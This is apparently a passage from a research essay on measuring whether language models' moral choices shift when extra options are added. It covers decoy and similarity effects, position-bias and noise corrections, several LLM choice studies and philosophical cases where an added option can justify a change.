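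If a model's choices violate the triangle condition, collecting more lists won't make their frequencies match the pairwise choices. A full ranking may still be a useful summary when the smallest possible gap between the two is a few points, but not when it is 20. It also applies only to the options the model ranked. Even GPT-5.2, the most consistent of the five models in the vignette study, ranked the sanctity violation worst of the seven at one severity level and least bad at another, so its ranking of seven vignettes can't be read as a ranking of seven moral principles.

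## Testing whether an added option shifts the choice between two others

A model's pairwise choices and its full rankings can also disagree because its preference between two options changes when it sees others beside them. Comparing the two orderings can't isolate this cause, since the question format changes along with the menu. A cleaner test keeps the format fixed. The researcher asks a model to choose between A and B, adds an option C, asks again and compares the odds:

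$$\Delta = \ln\frac{P(A \mid \{A,B,C\})}{P(B \mid \{A,B,C\})} - \ln\frac{P(A \mid \{A,B\})}{P(B \mid \{A,B\})}$$

IIA requires Δ to be zero. A positive value means adding C shifted the choice towards A. A shift of 0.1 raises the odds of choosing A over B by about 10%, and a shift of 0.69 doubles them.

### Removing position bias and noise

Position bias is strongest when two options are closely matched, which is also when an added option can most easily change the choice. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) measured position bias in a non-moral test by asking seven open models to choose between investment portfolios, with each pair shown in both orders. When one portfolio was plainly better, no model picked the same position both times. The models did so for 14% of pairs that traded return against risk, and for 42% of pairs designed to be equally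 attractive. Asking four of the models to reason first increased the bias in all four.

Averaging the log odds of choosing A over B across both orders cancels a constant bias toward the option listed first. If being first adds 0.7 to an option's log odds and A's log odds would be 0.2 without the bias, the measured values are 0.9 with A first and −0.5 with B first, which average to 0.2. Three options can be listed in six orders, and a balanced test uses all of them.

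Noise is harder to remove, because it makes the odds look as if they moved even when they didn't. Rajput and colleagues dealt with this in their test of Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option, by measuring every menu twice. If $n_2$ is the difference between the two measurements of the log odds on the two-option menu, and $n_3$ is the same for the three-option menu, they calculated

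$$y = \Delta^2 - \frac{n_2^2 + n_3^2}{2}$$

Suppose C has no effect, but each measurement of the log odds has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.10. The square of the measured Δ then averages 0.02, and so does the square of each repeat difference, so y averages zero, as it should. The square root of the average y is the typical size of the real shift.

The size of the shift doesn't show its direction. If adding C shifts the choice towards A in half of the dilemmas and equally towards B in the other half, y is positive but the average of Δ is zero, so a study needs to report both. Rajput and colleagues added 0.005 to every probability to keep the log odds finite when Jev gave an option zero probability.

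### Five kinds of added option

Different kinds of C test different theories of choice. The table uses the security-flaw dilemma, where A is care (telling all affected users at once and helping them secure their data) and B is fairness (publishing an open report with a compensation plan).

| Kind of option | Example | Predicted effect on care against fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Dominated decoy | Tell all affected users at once, but give them no help | Attraction: care gains |
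| Similar option | Phone the most exposed users and help them first | Similarity: care loses |
| Near-copy | Notify every affected user immediately and help them protect their data | Luce's rule: no change. Elimination by aspects: care's odds halve |
| Extreme | Fix the flaw and tell nobody outside the company | Compromise: care gains, as the middle course between secrecy and publicity |
| Unrelated option | Move the company to a new office | No change |

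*Attraction* means that a decoy makes the option that beats it look better. In the weak form, the decoy raises the odds of choosing care over fairness but not care's share of all choices. Someone with stable but varying preferences could behave this way. In the strong form, care's share rises too, which violates regularity, so no random utility model can explain it. The same distinction applies to the compromise effect.

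*Similarity* has the opposite effect. People who would have picked care because it gives users personal help may now pick the phone calls, while those who prefer a public report are unaffected, so care loses more than fairness does.

Adding a near-copy of one option is the most precise test, because two theories make exact and conflicting predictions about it. If care has a strength of 5 and fairness 3, fairness gets 37.5% of choices in the pair. Under Luce's rule, adding an equally strong copy of care gives shares of 38.5% for care, 38.5% for the copy and 23.1% for fairness, so fairness loses more than a third of its support. In elimination by aspects, a theory proposed by the psychologist Amos Tversky, the chooser picks a feature, drops every option that lacks it and repeats this until one remains. Care and its copy have the same features, so they survive or drop out together. Fairness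 keeps its 37.5%, and the other two split the remaining 62.5% equally. The odds of care over fairness fall by half, a shift of −0.69 in log-odds. Most people would call the second result more sensible, although it violates IIA.

### Why moral decoys are hard to write

A researcher can make a decoy product by raising only an item's price, but a moral option can rarely be made worse in one respect without changing in others. Telling users about the flaw without helping them shows them less care, but it leaves the engineers free to fix the software, and someone who values liberty may prefer to let users protect themselves. Telling users a week later delays the warning, but the company might have a fix ready by then, and attackers would have less time to exploit the flaw.

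Making the decoy bad enough to remove all doubt can also make it worse than both options. Doing nothing, for example, is worse than telling the users and worse than publishing a report, so it gives no reason to expect a shift towards either one. An attraction test needs an option that is clearly worse than care but not clearly worse than fairness.

Rath and colleagues found that even simple shapes can fail this requirement. They asked people to pick the rectangle with the largest area. For example, the target might be 10 units wide and 5 tall, the competitor 5 wide and 10 tall, and the decoy 10 wide and 4 tall. If width and height are compared separately, only the target dominates the decoy, because the decoy is wider than the competitor. But the target and competitor both have an area of 50 and the decoy has an area of 40, so the decoy is equally inferior to both. In a triangular layout,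 rectangles like these produced no attraction effect overall. The effect did appear with star-like shapes, which the researchers had designed so that the decoy looked much worse than the target but not than the competitor.

Their remedy is to test the decoy in pairs first. The target should beat the decoy far more than half the time, and the competitor should beat it only about half the time. The same check would work for moral options and would show whether the model treats the decoy as dominated. Human reviewers would still need to look for reasons in the decoy's favour, because the check can't establish that it really is morally worse.

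A decoy that passes is already incompatible with the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose care and fairness split evenly, care beats the decoy 95% of the time, and fairness and the decoy split evenly. If each option had one strength, the last two results would imply that care beats fairness 95% of the time. A mix of rankings can reproduce all three results:

| Ranking | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| Care, decoy, fairness | 47.5% |
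| Fairness, care, decoy | 47.5% |
| Decoy, care, fairness | 2.5% |
| Fairness, decoy, care | 2.5% |

This chooser picks care 47.5% of the time on the three-option menu, down from 50%. So if an experiment finds that care's share rises above 50%, neither fixed strengths nor varying preferences can explain the increase.

### What softmax guarantees

It may seem that a language model must satisfy IIA because of how it picks its next token. The model computes a score $u_i$ for each possible token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

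$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

Here τ is the temperature. If the tokens "A" and "B" stand for two options, the odds of "A" over "B" are $e^{(u_A - u_B)/\tau}$, which deptend on no other score. Buchanan and Foster prove that this is exactly a random utility model in which each option has a fixed score plus random noise, the form Yellott showed to be equivalent to Luce's rule.

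The model's scores depend on the prompt, which lists the options, so adding an option can change the scores of the others. Suppose care and fairness score 1.0 and 0.5 when the model sees only those two. At a temperature of 1, the odds of choosing care over fairness are 1.65 to 1. Including a third token with a score of −2 in the softmax would not change those odds if the prompt stayed the same. But adding a third option to the prompt might change the scores to 1.2 and 0.4, which gives odds of 2.23 to 1. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) would then fail, even though softmax preserves the odds between two tokens when their scores are fixed.

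*DeepHalo* (2026), a paper on modelling choices, separates the two influences. It writes the score of option j on menu S as

$$v_j(S) = v_j(\varnothing) + \sum_{k \neq j} v_j(\{k\}) + \dots$$

The first term is the option's own value. The later terms adjust that value for each other option on the menu and for combinations of options. A decoy effect is a positive adjustment to the option that dominates the decoy, while a similarity effect is a negative adjustment to the option that resembles the new one. IIA holds when the adjustments are the same for A and B, but a language model's architecture doesn't ensure this. Reasoning before answering gives C another way to affect the choice, because the model may write about C before it scores A and B.

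### Phones and job candidates

The early decoy studies used older models and non-moral tasks, so they matter today mainly for their methods. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) offered models two products that differed in price and quality, then added a decoy, which was a worse version of one of them. GPT-4 chose the more expensive product 38 percentage points more often when the decoy was a worse version of that product. A decoy for the cheaper product raised the share choosing it by 5 points, which was not statistically significant.

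Two of their negative results show how such a test can go wrong. Google's Flan-T5 chose the more expensive product almost every time before the decoy was added, so that product's share had almost no room to rise, and it fell by 18 points. OpenAI's original GPT-3 also appeared to show a reverse effect, but it was picking whichever option came last. A test avoids both problems if the initial choice is close to even and the results for each order of the options are available separately.

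In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as recruiters for six jobs. One nursing candidate had three years of clinical decision-making experience and six of patient care, and another had the reverse. A third candidate, the decoy, had two years of clinical decision-making and five of patient care, which was worse than the first candidate on both counts but included more patient care than the second. The prompt described the two skills as equally important. For GPT-4, they collected 100 answers for each of the six possible orders of the candidates.

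Adding the decoy raised the target's share for every job and both models, except when GPT-4 chose a mechanical engineer. In that case, the effect appeared once the decoy had the same degree as the target. These increases violated regularity because the target's absolute share rose. A warning that explained the effect and advised against it made no significant difference on average, but with only six jobs, the test could easily have missed a moderate one.

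Valkanova and Yordanov also varied the decoy's qualifications across the whole range. Decoys who were worse than both other candidates had little influence. GPT-4 showed signs of a compromise effect too. Adding a candidate with one year of the first skill and eight of the second made the candidate with three and six years the balanced choice, and GPT-4 chose that balanced candidate more often.

### A worse portfolio added to two good ones

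Buchanan and Foster's portfolio study covers newer models, again on a non-moral task. They tested six conditions of rational choice, describing each asset by its expected return and risk. Twelve models answered with a single token and no prior reasoning. All twelve favoured the better asset whenever one had both a higher return and a lower risk, and most of them rarely produced cycles.

For the IIA test, they added an asset with a lower return and a higher risk than both of the others. Such an asset is a decoy for neither, so this wasn't a test of attraction, but the odds between the original two should not have moved. The score for each menu was

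$$I = \frac{2}{1 + e^{|\Delta|}}$$

which is 1 if the odds stay the same and 0.5 if they change threefold. The last column below shows how much the odds would have to change, if they changed by the same factor on every menu, to give that model's average score.

| Model | Average IIA score | Equivalent change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 15-fold |
| GPT-4o | 0.301 | 5.6-fold |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.503 | 3.0-fold |
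| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.802 | 1.5-fold |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 1.2-fold |

Buchanan and Foster report that, of the six conditions, models score lowest on independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), but eleven of the twelve models scored even lower on treating two identical portfolios equally. They also report that the two failures tend to occur together, which would suggest that position bias causes both. But the correlation between the two scores across the twelve models is only about 0.24.

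The 15-fold change is misleading in one sense, because the score depends on changes in log odds and strong preferences therefore lower it. An extra point of expected return moves Gemma 4's log odds about 38 times as far as Llama's, so the same proportional disturbance lowers Gemma 4's score far more. When the researchers fine-tuned three copies of Llama to have the same attitude to risk but increasingly strong preferences, the average score fell from 0.948 to 0.496 as the strength quadrupled. Stronger preferences alone would have lowered it only to roughly 0.8, so the rest of the fall seems to be due to a real increase in sensitivity to the menu.

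Sampling error also lowers the scores of closed models such as GPT-4o, because the researchers had to estimate these models' odds from repeated answers and did not subtract the error. With 50 answers per menu and an even split, sampling error alone would give a score of about 0.85. It can't explain the results for the open models, because the researchers could read their exact odds.

Buchanan and Foster conclude that adding the asset changes the strength of a preference much more than its direction. If a model goes from picking A 99% of the time to 99.9%, the log odds of picking A rise by 2.3, but hardly any choices change. The conclusion fits the hiring study, where adding a candidate worse than both others barely changed the choice. But the portfolio study doesn't report how often the added asset reversed a preference, which would be the best evidence for the conclusion.

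### 299,463 calls to Jev

Rajput and colleagues ran the most careful test so far on Jev in October 2026. They fixed their hypotheses, materials and analysis code in advance and made 299,463 calls to the model. Jev's task was to sort short texts, mostly customer requests, by intent or topic. A was the correct label, and B was the wrong label that Jev was most likely to choose. They measured shifts on the 647 texts for which both labels had a realistic chance of being chosen.

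The test used five kinds of added label. The table covers the two main datasets, and the average direction is for menus that list the new label last.

| Added label | Typical size of shift | Average shift towards the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated field | 0.20–0.23 | +0.05 |
| Random, same field | 0.20–0.21 | +0.03 |
| Similar to the correct label | 0.26–0.31 | +0.01 (not distinguishable from zero) |
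| Similar to the wrong label | 0.24–0.32 | +0.10 |
| Paraphrase of the wrong label | 0.43–0.52 | +0.36 |

Every kind of added label shifted the log-odds by more than the run-to-run noise of 0.15 to 0.17, even unrelated labels, which Jev gave at most 0.1% of the probability. A shift of 0.20 turns an even choice into 55–45, and a shift of 0.52 turns it into 63–37. Across all the banking requests, including those with an obvious answer, adding one label changed the top choice 5–6% of the time, or 15% if the label was a paraphrase. Repeating the question unchanged did so 1% of the time.

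For most kinds of label, the average shift was much smaller than the typical size of a shift, because different texts produced shifts in opposite directions. Where there was a clear direction, it matched the similarity effect. Adding a label that resembled the wrong answer took probability from that answer, whereas the attraction effect would have increased it.

The evidence for a similarity effect is only half complete, because a label resembling the *correct* answer should have shifted Jev away from that answer, and it didn't. When the researchers listed that label first, it even shifted Jev towards the correct answer by 0.10. Perhaps any added label shifts Jev slightly towards the correct answer. A general shift of about 0.05, plus or minus a similarity effect of about 0.05, would give both the +0.10 and the +0.01, and the unrelated and random labels produced shifts of nearly 0.05. This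 explanation would not obviously carry over to moral dilemmas, since they have no correct answer.

The results also don't rule out an attraction effect in Jev, so they don't conflict with the hiring study. A label that resembles the wrong answer isn't a worse version of it, and the study included no dominated decoys or compromise options.

The paraphrase gave the near-copy test a mixed result.

| | Correct label | Wrong label | Paraphrase |
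|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 65.6% | 34.4% | – |
| Luce's rule predicts | 49% | 26% | 26% |
| Elimination by aspects predicts | 65.6% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Observed | 64.0% | 23.6% | 12.4% |

The correct label kept nearly all its probability, as elimination by aspects predicts, but the original wording and the paraphrase did not split the rest equally. This is moderately reassuring for lists of moral options. If other models behave like Jev, listing "tell the users" in two wordings would take little probability from the other options, but each wording would look less popular than the option really is.

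Longer menus caused larger shifts. With unrelated labels as padding, the typical shift grew from 0.26 with four options to 1.02 with 255. A shift of 1.02 changes the odds almost threefold.

Results from two comparison models support the explanation based on prompts. Kev-4B scores each label separately before converting the scores to probabilities, and one added label moved its odds by only 0.01 to 0.03. A version of Alibaba's Qwen model that read the whole list in its prompt had shifts of 0.70 to 1.10. Separate scoring thus came close to satisfying IIA, but adding a near-copy of the wrong label still lowered the correct label's probability in Kev-4B, much as Luce's rule predicts.

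Rajput and colleagues also tried asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label. Adding labels then had almost no effect (a shift below 0.02), but picking the label with the highest probability of "yes" was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than asking Jev to choose. Accuracy doesn't apply to moral dilemmas, but the method has a different drawback there, because a model can approve of an option without putting it first. When Jotautaitė and colleagues asked GPT-4o about each course of action alone, sanctity came second and fairness fifth, the reverse of their places in its pairwise ordering.

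### The missing moral test

No published study appears to have added a dominated decoy to a moral dilemma and measured how language models respond. Choi and colleagues added options to 307 dilemmas, but these were attractive alternatives that many people and models chose. Jotautaitė and colleagues told GPT-4o to make all six options equally convincing, which rules out deliberate decoys. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) added irrelevant text to dilemmas and left the options alone. *Think Before You Lie* (2026), a study of when models recommend honesty, mentions that a third option could change preferences but treats the question as out of scope. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) covers both the attraction and compromise effects, but for purchases, with models imitating individual people.

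A good moral test would start with dilemmas in which the model chooses A and B about equally often. The answers used to select these dilemmas should not count in the results, because some pairs will look even only by chance. In later answers, their shares would tend to move back toward their true values with or without adding a decoy.

Each dilemma then needs two decoys, a worse version of A and a worse version of B. Comparing the two three-option menus with each other cancels any effect of having a third option, such as Jev's possible push towards the correct label. Ajayi and colleagues' seven-step ladders are a useful model for the decoys because each step is a slightly better version of the last, though few of the ladders deal with moral matters. Each decoy should pass the pairwise check from the rectangle study, and reviewers should be unable to name a moral consideration in its favour.

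The test would need only 12,600 questions. With 100 dilemmas and 18 answers per menu, spread evenly over the possible orders of the options, each kind of menu gets 1,800 answers. A rise in the target's share from 50% to 55% would then be about three standard errors. The pair and the two three-option menus take 5,400 questions, and checking both decoys against both options takes another 7,200. The effect may vary between dilemmas, so the final uncertainty should be estimated by resampling whole dilemmas.

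Asking the model to rank the options in the same menus would show whether adding C changes the order of A and B, which first choices alone can't show. If the model's preferences vary between requests and it ranks options by sorting one draw of them, adding C should not change how often A ranks above B, whatever C is. For example, a near-copy of care can take first place from care half the time, but it should not make care rank below fairness more often. A shift in first choices but not in rankings would therefore point to ordinary substitution between similar options. If the relative ranking of A and B also shifted, the preference between them would itself have changed with the menu.

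## When an added option gives a good reason to choose differently

A decoy test can show that a model's preference between two options depends on which other options are available, but that dependence isn't necessarily a mistake. Philosophers and economists have described sensible people whose choices also change when options are added, sometimes as drastically as in any decoy effect. Researchers therefore need a way to tell justified shifts from unjustified ones.

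### The case for consistency

Chernoff's condition is the basic requirement for a chooser who always gives the same answer to the same question. If the chooser takes A and rejects B on a small menu, it must not take B on a larger menu that still includes A. A model would violate this condition if it always chose care over fairness in the pair question about the security flaw, but always chose fairness once loyalty was a third option. It would also violate regularity and IIA, because fairness's choice share would rise from 0% to 100%.

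This is a reasonable requirement for a chooser. The manager isn't going to handle the flaw quietly inside the company, so the decision is still between telling the users and publishing a report, and neither of those options has changed. If the choice changes anyway, whoever writes the menu can steer the model, for example toward recommending a public report, just by adding a third option that nobody would pick. A preference for care over fairness that appears on only one menu is also a poor guide to what the model will do on the next.

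### A diner, a fruit tray and an arbitrator

The earliest well-known counterexamples come from a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) retells one about a restaurant that offers steak or fish. A customer orders fish, then switches to steak when the waiter says that frog's legs and fried snails are also available. He likes good steak best but doesn't trust an ordinary kitchen to cook it, and in his experience only good restaurants serve frog's legs and snails.

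Amartya Sen (1993) added further examples in *Internal Consistency of Choice*. In one, a woman accepts an invitation to coffee from a man she met a few hours ago. When he says that they could also smoke marijuana, she goes home instead, because she has learned something about him.

Both people violate Chernoff's condition, but neither seems irrational, because the extra option gave them new information. The effect should disappear if they already had that information. A customer who already knew that the kitchen was excellent would order steak from the two-dish menu. Researchers can test a model in the same way, by adding the information to the pair question and checking whether the odds between the two options then match those on the larger menu.

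In Sen's fruit tray example, an added option changes a guest's choice for a reason other than information. A guest who would like an apple takes a pear when the tray holds only one apple, because taking the last one is rude. If there is a second apple, the guest takes an apple.

Luce and Raiffa's other example is about fairness. An arbitrator divides benefits between two people and considers how far each falls short of the most they could have had. In this version, which uses invented numbers, the arbitrator chooses the division that makes the larger shortfall as small as possible.

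| Division (first person–second person) | Larger shortfall without 0–10 on the menu | Larger shortfall with 0–10 on the menu |
|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 5 | 10 |
| 7–3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5–5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0–10 | – | 10 |

Without the 0–10 division, the second person can get at most 5, so 7–3 leaves them 2 short of their maximum and the first person 3 short. Once 0–10 is possible, 7–3 leaves the second person 7 short, and the arbitrator switches to 5–5. The arbitrator would never choose 0–10, but adding it increases how much the second person gives up under 7–3.

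Sen concludes that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

### Saving one child when both are within reach

In some moral cases, adding an option changes whether another option is permissible. The philosopher Joe Horton calls one of these the all or nothing problem. *Twin pregnancy reduction is not an ‘all or nothing’ problem* summarises his original case, in which a collapsing building is about to crush two children. A bystander can do nothing, save one child but have their own arms crushed, or save both children and suffer the same injury.

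Doing nothing seems permissible because the sacrifice is so great. Saving only one child seems wrong because saving both would require no greater sacrifice, though saving one would be heroic if saving both were impossible. Suppose half of all bystanders are willing to make the sacrifice. If bystanders can save only one child, half do so and half do nothing. If they can save both, half save both, half do nothing and nobody saves just one. The odds of saving one over doing nothing fall from even to zero, which violates IIA but not regularity. If Horton's two claims are right, none of the bystanders has done anything wrong.

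The second-best option is harder to identify. If doing nothing is permissible and saving one child is wrong, it seems to follow that the bystander ought to save neither rather than one, which Horton finds implausible. He answers that anyone willing to save one child ought to save both or, failing that, do the next best thing and save one. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, objects that on this view nobody who makes a sacrifice for others ever goes beyond their duty, because their willingness to make the sacrifice makes it a duty.

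Pummer denies that when one option is permissible and another is wrong, a person should always choose the permissible one over the wrong one. He imagines two buttons. One saves a hundred children, the other saves the same hundred and another child's foot, and pressing either means an excruciating death for the person who presses it. Pressing neither is permissible and pressing the first is wrong, but it would be absurd to tell someone who won't press the second that they must therefore let the hundred die. In Pummer's view, a person who isn't going to do the best thing may do the next best, but doesn't have to.

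A model asked for a full ranking faces the same difficulty. If it ranks the options by whether they are permissible, doing nothing comes second and saving one comes last. If it ranks them by what to do when the first option is unavailable, saving one comes second. Saving one isn't wrong in a pair question that leaves out saving both. A model with sensible moral views could therefore rank saving one last and still choose it over doing nothing in the pair. The ranking request should make clear which ordering is wanted.

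The philosopher Frances Kamm described a case that is even harder to represent with pairwise orderings. A trolley is heading for five people. Turning it would kill one bystander, while hurling the same bystander at it would stop the trolley and leave him paralysed. Many people think that turning the trolley is permissible, but that hurling the bystander is not when it is the only way to save the five. If both are possible, however, hurling seems permissible, because it is better for the bystander, who would otherwise die. Kamm calls this *secondary permissibility*. Pummer explains in another paper that hurling becomes permissible as a substitute for turning.

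Someone who shares these intuitions, and saves the five whenever it is permissible, would answer as follows.

| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| Do nothing, hurl | Do nothing |
| Do nothing, turn | Turn |
| Turn, hurl | Hurl |
| Do nothing, turn, hurl | Hurl |

The three pair choices form a perfect cycle, so no mix of rankings can reproduce them. Adding "turn" to the first menu raises the share of choices for hurling from 0% to 100%. This violates regularity and looks like an attraction effect, since turning is the worse option for the man who gets hurt. A cycle in a model's moral choices is therefore not proof of confusion. But this defense wouldn't apply to the cycles that Wasson and colleagues found, because their vignettes describe unrelated violations, none of which is a substitute for another.

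### How much context an option can include

Defenders of consistency can reply that these people were not choosing between the same options each time. Taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two, and saving one child when both could be saved is different from saving the only child within reach. If the options are described with this context, nobody in the examples has reversed a preference.

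Without some limit, the reply can excuse any pattern of choices across menus. Bhattacharyya and colleagues consider the extreme version, in which each option's description includes the whole menu. The guest then chooses "an apple from a tray with one apple and ten pears". Because no two menus have an option in common, violating Chernoff's condition is logically impossible, even for a model that chooses at random from each new menu.

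Their solution is to let a stated criterion decide which differences between options count. If the guest's criterion is not to take the last fruit of its kind, taking an apple from a tray with two apples is the same option as taking one from a tray with five. A guest who took an apple when there were two, but took a pear after somebody added three more apples, would still be inconsistent.

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, make consistency conditional on a norm that comes from outside the choices. They remove the options the norm forbids and apply the usual conditions to the rest, so two menus with the same permitted options must lead to the same choice. This is easy to test, but Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that people sometimes break a norm knowingly. For example, a guest who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years might take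 the last one. The method also doesn't suit the arbitrator, who is concerned with shortfalls but doesn't rule out any division outright.

Under either approach, someone has to say which features matter, and the choices themselves can't settle that. Redescription therefore leaves Sen's argument standing.

### A rule for judging a shift

For language models, the practical solution is to write down the relevant features before collecting answers. A shift between A and B then counts against the model if the added option brings no new information about the situation, no new reason for or against A or B, and no feasible way to resolve the conflict. If the option brings one of these, the shift may be justified, provided it goes in the direction the reason supports.

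The table applies this to the choice between care (telling and helping all affected users) and fairness (publishing a report with a compensation plan).

| Added option | What it brings | Verdict on a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Release the fix that the engineers finished this morning | Information that a fix exists | A move towards the report makes sense, because attackers could do less with it |
| Help the users and also warn other firms with the same flaw, at no extra cost | A reason not to settle for care alone | Care should lose ground, like saving one child |
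| Help the users now and publish the report once the flaw is fixed | A feasible remedy | Choices can move to it from both sides; a change in the odds between care and fairness still needs a reason |
| Care in different words | Nothing | Any loss for fairness is a fault |
| Tell the users but withhold help that would cost nothing | Nothing | Any change in the odds is a fault |

Two wordings of care can split its support, so researchers should add their shares before comparing the total with fairness's share. By this standard, Jev's response to a paraphrase in the non-moral labelling test was only a small fault, because the other label lost less than two percentage points.

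The copy also has to describe the same action. Sen's second apple is a near-copy of the first, but taking one leaves the other for somebody else. A second place in a lifeboat would matter for the same reason.

Adding a worse variant of an option can also give a good reason to choose differently, as in Kamm's trolley case. Turning the trolley is worse for the bystander than hurling him, but it is easier to justify on its own, so its availability gives a reason to hurl him. A safe decoy must therefore be worse for someone than the option it resembles, better for nobody and no easier to justify. Such a decoy can't help justify that option in the way that turning helps justify hurling. It also can't affect the arbitrator's reasoning, because it doesn't raise the most that anyone could have had.

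Reviewers won't always agree on whether an added option gives a good reason to choose differently. When they disagree, it would be better to report those shifts in choice separately than to force a decision.

### What people do when the menu grows

Self-sacrifice is one such disputed option. A bystander can turn a trolley away from five people and onto one other person, or onto a third track where the bystander is standing. As a post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre explains, Judith Jarvis Thomson believes the bystander may refuse to die but may not then turn the trolley onto the other person. Kamm disagrees. She holds that if harming someone is permissible when there is no alternative, it need not become impermissible just because the agent could impose the harm another way and doesn't.

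Choi and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Ezio Di Nucci in which introducing a self-sacrifice option made people substantially less willing to intervene in the standard trolley case. This shift is in the direction Thomson's argument supports, but it doesn't show that she is right. If a model shifted the same way, we shouldn't treat the change as a mistake without further evidence.

Compromises are less controversial. Choi and colleagues also describe a 2022 experiment in which Guzmán and colleagues gave 1,745 people dilemmas about war, with intermediate options that partly satisfied both conflicting values. Of these people, 71% chose an intermediate option in at least one condition. That figure includes anyone who compromised even once, so compromises could be a much smaller share of all judgments.

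Other shifts are harder to defend. Most people think it wrong to push a heavy person onto the tracks to stop a train that would kill five others. In the 1990s the philosopher Peter Unger argued that adding irrelevant options would overturn this judgment. *When killing the heavy man seems right* (Wiegmann and Meyer, 2015) studied the effect of adding options to trolley dilemmas. *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options* (Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer, 2020) tested Unger's claim on lay people and expert moral philosophers, and found that the extra options raised ratings for pushing overall. Under Kamm's argument, this shift would be justified only if one of the extra options was a permissible act that harmed the same heavy person more. Without such an option or some other new reason, the shift counts as a fault.

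The researchers included philosophers because some people defend thought experiments by arguing that experts have better intuitions. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, still considered that claim unsettled when they ran a large online study of how irrelevant factors affect philosophers' judgments. Agreement with people, or even with experts, therefore doesn't by itself show that a model's shift is sound.

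### 307 dilemmas with two ways out

The main evidence on how language models respond to added moral options comes from MoralAltDataset, which Choi and colleagues released in June 2026. It contains 156 dilemmas based on film plots and 151 about situations that an AI system might face. Each dilemma has two added options. The compromise keeps a core aim from each original option, while the reframed option changes the terms of the conflict, for example by bringing in someone whom neither original option considered. People wrote the added options for 164 dilemmas. GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143, and the researchers filtered the results.

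The table shows how often people and models chose either of the two added options.

| Who chose | When people wrote them | When GPT-5 wrote them |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Average of 15 models | 41.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 90.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (smallest gap) | 52.4% | 66.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B (largest gap) | 23.2% | 74.8% |

Models aren't wrong to choose a workable compromise, but the doubling of their average needs an explanation. GPT-5's preference for its own writing can't be the main one, because other companies' models show similar gaps. The two sources covered different dilemmas, so GPT-5's set may have contained conflicts with better compromises available. But people chose the added options about equally often in both sets, so the difference in dilemmas probably doesn't fully explain the doubling.

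GPT-5 may also have written better options. When other raters judged options for the same dilemmas, GPT-5's compromises won 58.0% of their comparisons and human-written ones won 29.3%. Better quality would be a good reason for the models to choose GPT-5's options, but it wouldn't explain why the people in the choice experiment didn't respond to it. The models may instead favour text that reads like a language model's. A follow-up could offer each human-written option in its original wording and, in a separate trial, in GPT-5's rewording. The action would be the same in both, so it would be a fault if the models chose the reworded version much more often.

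The instructions also affected how often models chose an added option. The main prompt asked them to consider whether each option was ethical, feasible and helpful in resolving the conflict, and the last criterion favours a compromise. The 12 models that the researchers tested with other prompts chose an added option 58% of the time on average with the main prompt and 49% with a neutral one.

Choi and colleagues also report that models agree with people more often when people choose an added option. In those cases, the models also chose an added option 69% of the time in the film dilemmas and 65% in the AI dilemmas. When people chose an original option, the models also chose an original option only about 50% of the time. But the models chose an added option in about 60% of all dilemmas, so by chance they would agree with people about 60% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second.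 Compared with chance, the models agreed with people slightly more when people chose an original option.

Adding options can also change which values a model appears to hold. In the film dilemmas, freedom's share of the values behind the chosen options fell by 4.4 to 7.5 percentage points in the seven models with published figures, compared with 0.8 points in people. Wisdom's share rose in all seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned the values, and a compromise is easy to label as wise. The fall in freedom's share therefore doesn't show that the models have become less likely to choose freedom over any particular competing value.

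These results show that the menu affects choices, but they don't test IIA. That would require comparing the odds between the two original options across menus, and the paper's text and tables don't give those odds for either menu. Pooling the choices of A and of B across dilemmas wouldn't help, because the letters stand for different things in each dilemma and opposite switches could cancel out.

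Counting reversals would be more informative. With one majority answer per dilemma and menu, a reversal means that a model chose A from the pair and B from the four options, or the other way round. Each reversal would violate Chernoff's condition. The average model stayed with an original option in roughly 120 of the 307 dilemmas, and if the public dataset includes the individual answers, anyone could check those dilemmas for reversals. Some reversals would be noise, so the count should be compared with how often the answer changes when the model is given the same pair again. A low count would be only mild evidence of stable preferences, because the model probably chose an added option in the dilemmas where its original preference was weak, and those dilemmas can't show a reversal.

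## Which format better predicts choices in new scenarios

An ordering of a model's moral priorities is most useful if it predicts what the model will choose in untested situations. Testing these predictions also lets researchers compare pairwise choices with full rankings without first deciding which format shows the model's real preferences. They can build one ordering from each format using the same scenarios, then check which better predicts the model's choices in new ones. No published study appears to have done this full comparison on moral scenarios, though several have done parts of it.

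### Scoring the predictions

Accuracy is the share of choices that a method predicts correctly. *Log loss* also takes confidence into account. The loss for each choice is −ln p, where p is the probability the method gave to the option the model chose, and the score is the average loss. A method that always predicts 50% scores 0.69. A 90% prediction has a loss of 0.11 when it is right and 2.30 when it is wrong.

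A perfect score is impossible if the model's own answers vary. If the model chooses care over fairness in 80% of trials of one question, the best possible forecast has an accuracy of 80% and a log loss of 0.50. Two answers to that question agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). This is lower than the highest achievable accuracy, but a researcher can use the agreement rate to calculate that maximum.

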